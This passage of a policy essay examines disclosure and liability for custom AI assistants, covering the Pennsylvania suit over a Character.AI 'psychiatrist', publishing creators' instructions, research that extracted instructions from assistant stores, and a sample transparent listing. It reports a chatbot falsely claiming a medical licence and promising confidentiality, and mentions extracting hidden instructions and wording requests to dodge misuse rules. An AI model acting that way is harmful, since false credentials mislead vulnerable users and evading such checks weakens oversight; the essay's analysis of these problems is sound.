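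The AI Act adds less than its name suggests. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Inside ChatGPT it usually is. A custom GPT that announces it is an AI and then overstates what it can do has met this duty. (The original timetable applied the duty from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July, so anyone relying on a particular date should check the current text.)

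### Creator or platform?

The platform may share responsibility for a false description with the creator, who is the more obvious person to blame. OpenAI's terms require creators to promise that their descriptions are accurate. But the platform runs the model, ranks the listing and may have promoted it, and its own software, GPT Builder, may have written the description.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Its protection is much less clear for text that a service's own model wrote. A description that GPT Builder drafted and a creator approved without reading is a particularly hard case, and no court seems to have ruled on one.

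AB 489 doesn't settle the question either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis written before the bill passed, describes developers and deployers as facing the same oversight, but the final text defines neither term. OpenAI developed the model, but a creator who configured it and made it available to the public could count as a developer, a deployer or both.

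In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the role-play platform Character.AI, over a character called Emilie. Its listing was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator found Emilie by searching for "psychiatry" and told it that he felt sad and empty. Emilie raised the possibility of depression and offered to book an assessment. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times.

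The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, but the state wants an injunction against the company. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), says the central allegation is that the company let its chatbot pose as a licensed psychiatrist. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Character.AI declined to discuss the case but said user-created characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. That defence is plausible for a role-play site, but it would be harder to make for a store with a "legal" or "medical" assistant that people open to get work done.

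The case may never resolve the question. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found one substantive ruling in the lawsuits over harm from chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of a mother's claims against Character.AI proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects rather than ideas expressed in it. A false description could arguably count as either a defect or an expressed idea, and the parties settled before the court went any further. Florida and at least six other states have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, but none of the suits had produced a ruling by 25 October 2026.

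OpenAI has been on notice about the issue since at least December 2025, when 42 state attorneys general warned it, Character.AI and 11 other companies that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal, according to Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor*. A private lawsuit covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* makes a similar accusation about ChatGPT itself, which has no outside creator to share the blame.

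### Publishing the instructions

These rules all address deception, but none of them lets users check a description that is merely vague. Showing the assistant's instructions beside the description would be the most direct way to do that.

If the platform displayed an assistant's instructions, a user could see the line "Cover England only" or "recommend Larkfield Law and no other firm" before typing anything. Most users wouldn't read several pages of instructions, but one reviewer or rival could read them and warn others. The platform would have to display the live text, because a copy that the creator pastes into the listing could go out of date just as the description does.

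Even then, a user couldn't tell from the instructions what was in the attached files, what an outside server did with their data, or whether the model followed the instructions.

Some platforms already let creators publish their instructions. Hou and colleagues recorded how many they could obtain from each store in 2024.

| Store | Apps collected | Instructions obtained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
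| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 72.74% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 36.65% |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.80% |
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.46% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 2.87% |

The GPT Store's 3.46% is the share of instructions the researchers managed to recover, since creators there couldn't publish them, whereas the shares on FlowGPT and Poe mostly reflect creators' choices. FlowGPT may attract people who enjoy sharing prompts, so a store full of businesses might not reach 73%. Still, many creators will clearly publish their instructions if they can.

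Publishing the instructions didn't produce accurate descriptions, however. In the same study, mismatches were more common on FlowGPT and Poe than in the GPT Store. The result doesn't suggest that creators correct their descriptions once the public can see the instructions. It also isn't evidence that openness makes descriptions worse, because the scorer was unreliable and the stores host different kinds of assistant.

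The usual objection to publishing a custom GPT's instructions is that others could copy it. Soon after custom GPTs launched, someone who had obtained the full instructions of one complained in a forum thread, *Custom GPT Prompts Can Be Recovered Publicly*, that people could clone GPTs privately and avoid paying for them, which would defeat the purpose of a store. The objection is strongest for an assistant that consists only of its instructions. If an assistant's value comes from a private database that it reaches through an action, publishing the instructions gives away very little.

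Willison, by contrast, argued in November 2023 that creators should assume their instructions will leak and publish them, as he did with his own, because a persistent user will eventually get anything a creator puts into a GPT. He also didn't want to use a GPT whose instructions he couldn't see, since a stranger could have used them to make ChatGPT behave oddly without his knowledge. He wanted OpenAI to add a "view source" option, on by default, though he expected this to be unpopular. He thought OpenAI's hints about a marketplace gave creators the false impression that the company could protect their secrets.

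If Willison is right, hiding the instructions mostly keeps them from honest users, since a competitor who wants them will extract them. That seems a good argument about any single popular GPT, but it works less well for the store as a whole. Limits on how often Hou and colleagues could interact with GPTs made their work very slow, and more than 96% of the instructions in their collection remained unread. Hiding the instructions did reduce the number of people who saw them, even if it would have stopped almost no one who was set on copying a particular GPT.

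Creators also worry that disclosing their instructions would help attackers, because someone who has read any rules for spotting misuse can word requests to avoid triggering them. But a safeguard that depends on secrecy is usually weak already, and passwords and access keys don't belong in instructions. Some instructions need to stay secret for reasons other than security. An assistant that runs a murder mystery has to keep the murderer's name from the players, and a tutoring assistant may need an answer key that students can't see.

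A reasonable compromise would be to show instructions by default but let creators withhold them, with a visible note saying so. A creator who withheld them would still have to disclose any commercial tie or limit on coverage. The move to skills makes part of this argument moot, because people can often already read a skill's instructions.

### Disclosures that keep the instructions private

A platform could also generate a summary from the assistant's configuration each time the creator pressed Update. Users would learn about the assistant's limits and commercial ties without seeing the wording of the creator's instructions, and the summary would stay current when they changed.

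An open-ended request for a summary would probably produce more text like "a comprehensive tool". It would be better to ask fixed questions about which places the assistant covers, whose products it recommends, what it refuses to do, and whether its instructions tell it to hide anything from users. Where the configuration has no answer, the summary should read "Not stated". Users would have to trust the model that wrote the summary, since they couldn't compare it with the original, and a dishonest creator could write instructions designed to make the summary misleading. The platform would also be making a public claim about the assistant, which may be one reason for it to hesitate.

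Tools and data recipients are easier to disclose because the platform can copy them from the configuration. ChatGPT's "Privacy settings" menu already names the domains that a GPT's actions contact. A better entry would name the recipient and the data, and would appear before the first message. For example, a housing assistant's entry might read "Sends your postcode to Larkfield Law," and the user could then decide whether that made sense. The entry would not show what happens to the data afterwards.

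In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, which told testers that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". In November, the bankrupt company was offering users' private conversations for sale or license along with other assets, with an auction scheduled for 1 December. Even a list of data recipients that was accurate when a user read it might not have included the eventual buyer.

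Showing the date of each change would take almost no work. If a listing showed that the creator last edited the description in March and the instructions in November, a user would know to test the description before relying on it. The dates should also cover files, actions and the model, including changes the platform makes. They wouldn't reveal what had changed, so fixing a typo would look the same as adding a hidden recommendation. A creator could also make an outdated description look current with a trivial edit.

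### Independent test results

Test results are the only one of these disclosures that would show a user how well the assistant works, but they are also the easiest to make misleading. "Scored 90%" is nearly useless without the number of questions, who wrote and marked them, who paid for the test, the date, the model and the unmodified model's score on the same questions. With those details, a user could judge the result and perhaps repeat part of the test, but still wouldn't know how the assistant handles questions that weren't in it.

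According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, make California the third state with a recognised system for auditing AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. Another new law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Formal audits will probably cost far too much for the creator of a free assistant, but a platform could commission them for its most popular medical and legal assistants.

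Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that from 1 January 2027, developers of AI that supports clinical decisions must give organisations using it, such as hospitals and clinics, a statement of its intended uses and foreseeable risks. They must also document how they evaluated its performance and limitations. A patient who opens a medical assistant in a store gets no such document, even though, unlike a clinic, the patient has no experts who could test the product.

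It makes sense to ask creators for more evidence when their descriptions make bigger claims. An assistant that offers to rewrite emails politely doesn't need an audit, but if a description calls an assistant an expert in eviction law, its creator should support the claim with a test result or remove the word "expert".

### A model listing

Suppose Larkfield Law moves its housing assistant to a plugin in January 2027. The old listing was generic, and the instructions told the assistant not to mention who made it. The firm deletes that instruction, adds a tool that finds its nearest office, and pays a housing adviser with no other connection to the firm to test the assistant. Everything in the table is invented.

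| Part | Generic original | Model listing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Housing Helper | Larkfield Renting Help (England) |
| Description | "Your friendly guide to renting." | "Explains renting rules in England and drafts letters to landlords. AI, not a solicitor. Made by Larkfield Law, the only firm it recommends. No court forms." |
| Sample prompt | "Ask me anything!" | "Write to my landlord about the broken heating." |
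| Creator | "HH Team" | Larkfield Law, with a verified web domain |
| Sources | None given | A tenants' guide from 2023. Doesn't search the web, so may miss newer rules |
| Data | None given | Sends your postcode to Larkfield Law if you ask for its nearest office |
| Last changes | None given | Description and instructions: 8 January 2027. Model: 20 January 2027 |
| Test | None given | 12 January 2027: passed 18 of 20 questions; ordinary ChatGPT passed 17. A housing adviser wrote and marked them; Larkfield Law paid. Not repeated since the model changed |

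The new description is about 150 characters long, and "England" is also in the name, where a search page is least likely to cut it off. The sentence about Larkfield Law has to be there because it will probably lose the firm some users. A platform could fill in the data and the dates automatically. If the platform has no field for the sources or the test, the firm can put them on its own website and link to them.

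A firm would be most tempted to leave out the test row, because a tenant who reads it may reasonably decide to use ordinary ChatGPT, which doesn't recommend Larkfield Law. Few creators would volunteer that comparison, so a platform that wants users to see it will probably have to run the test and publish the result itself.
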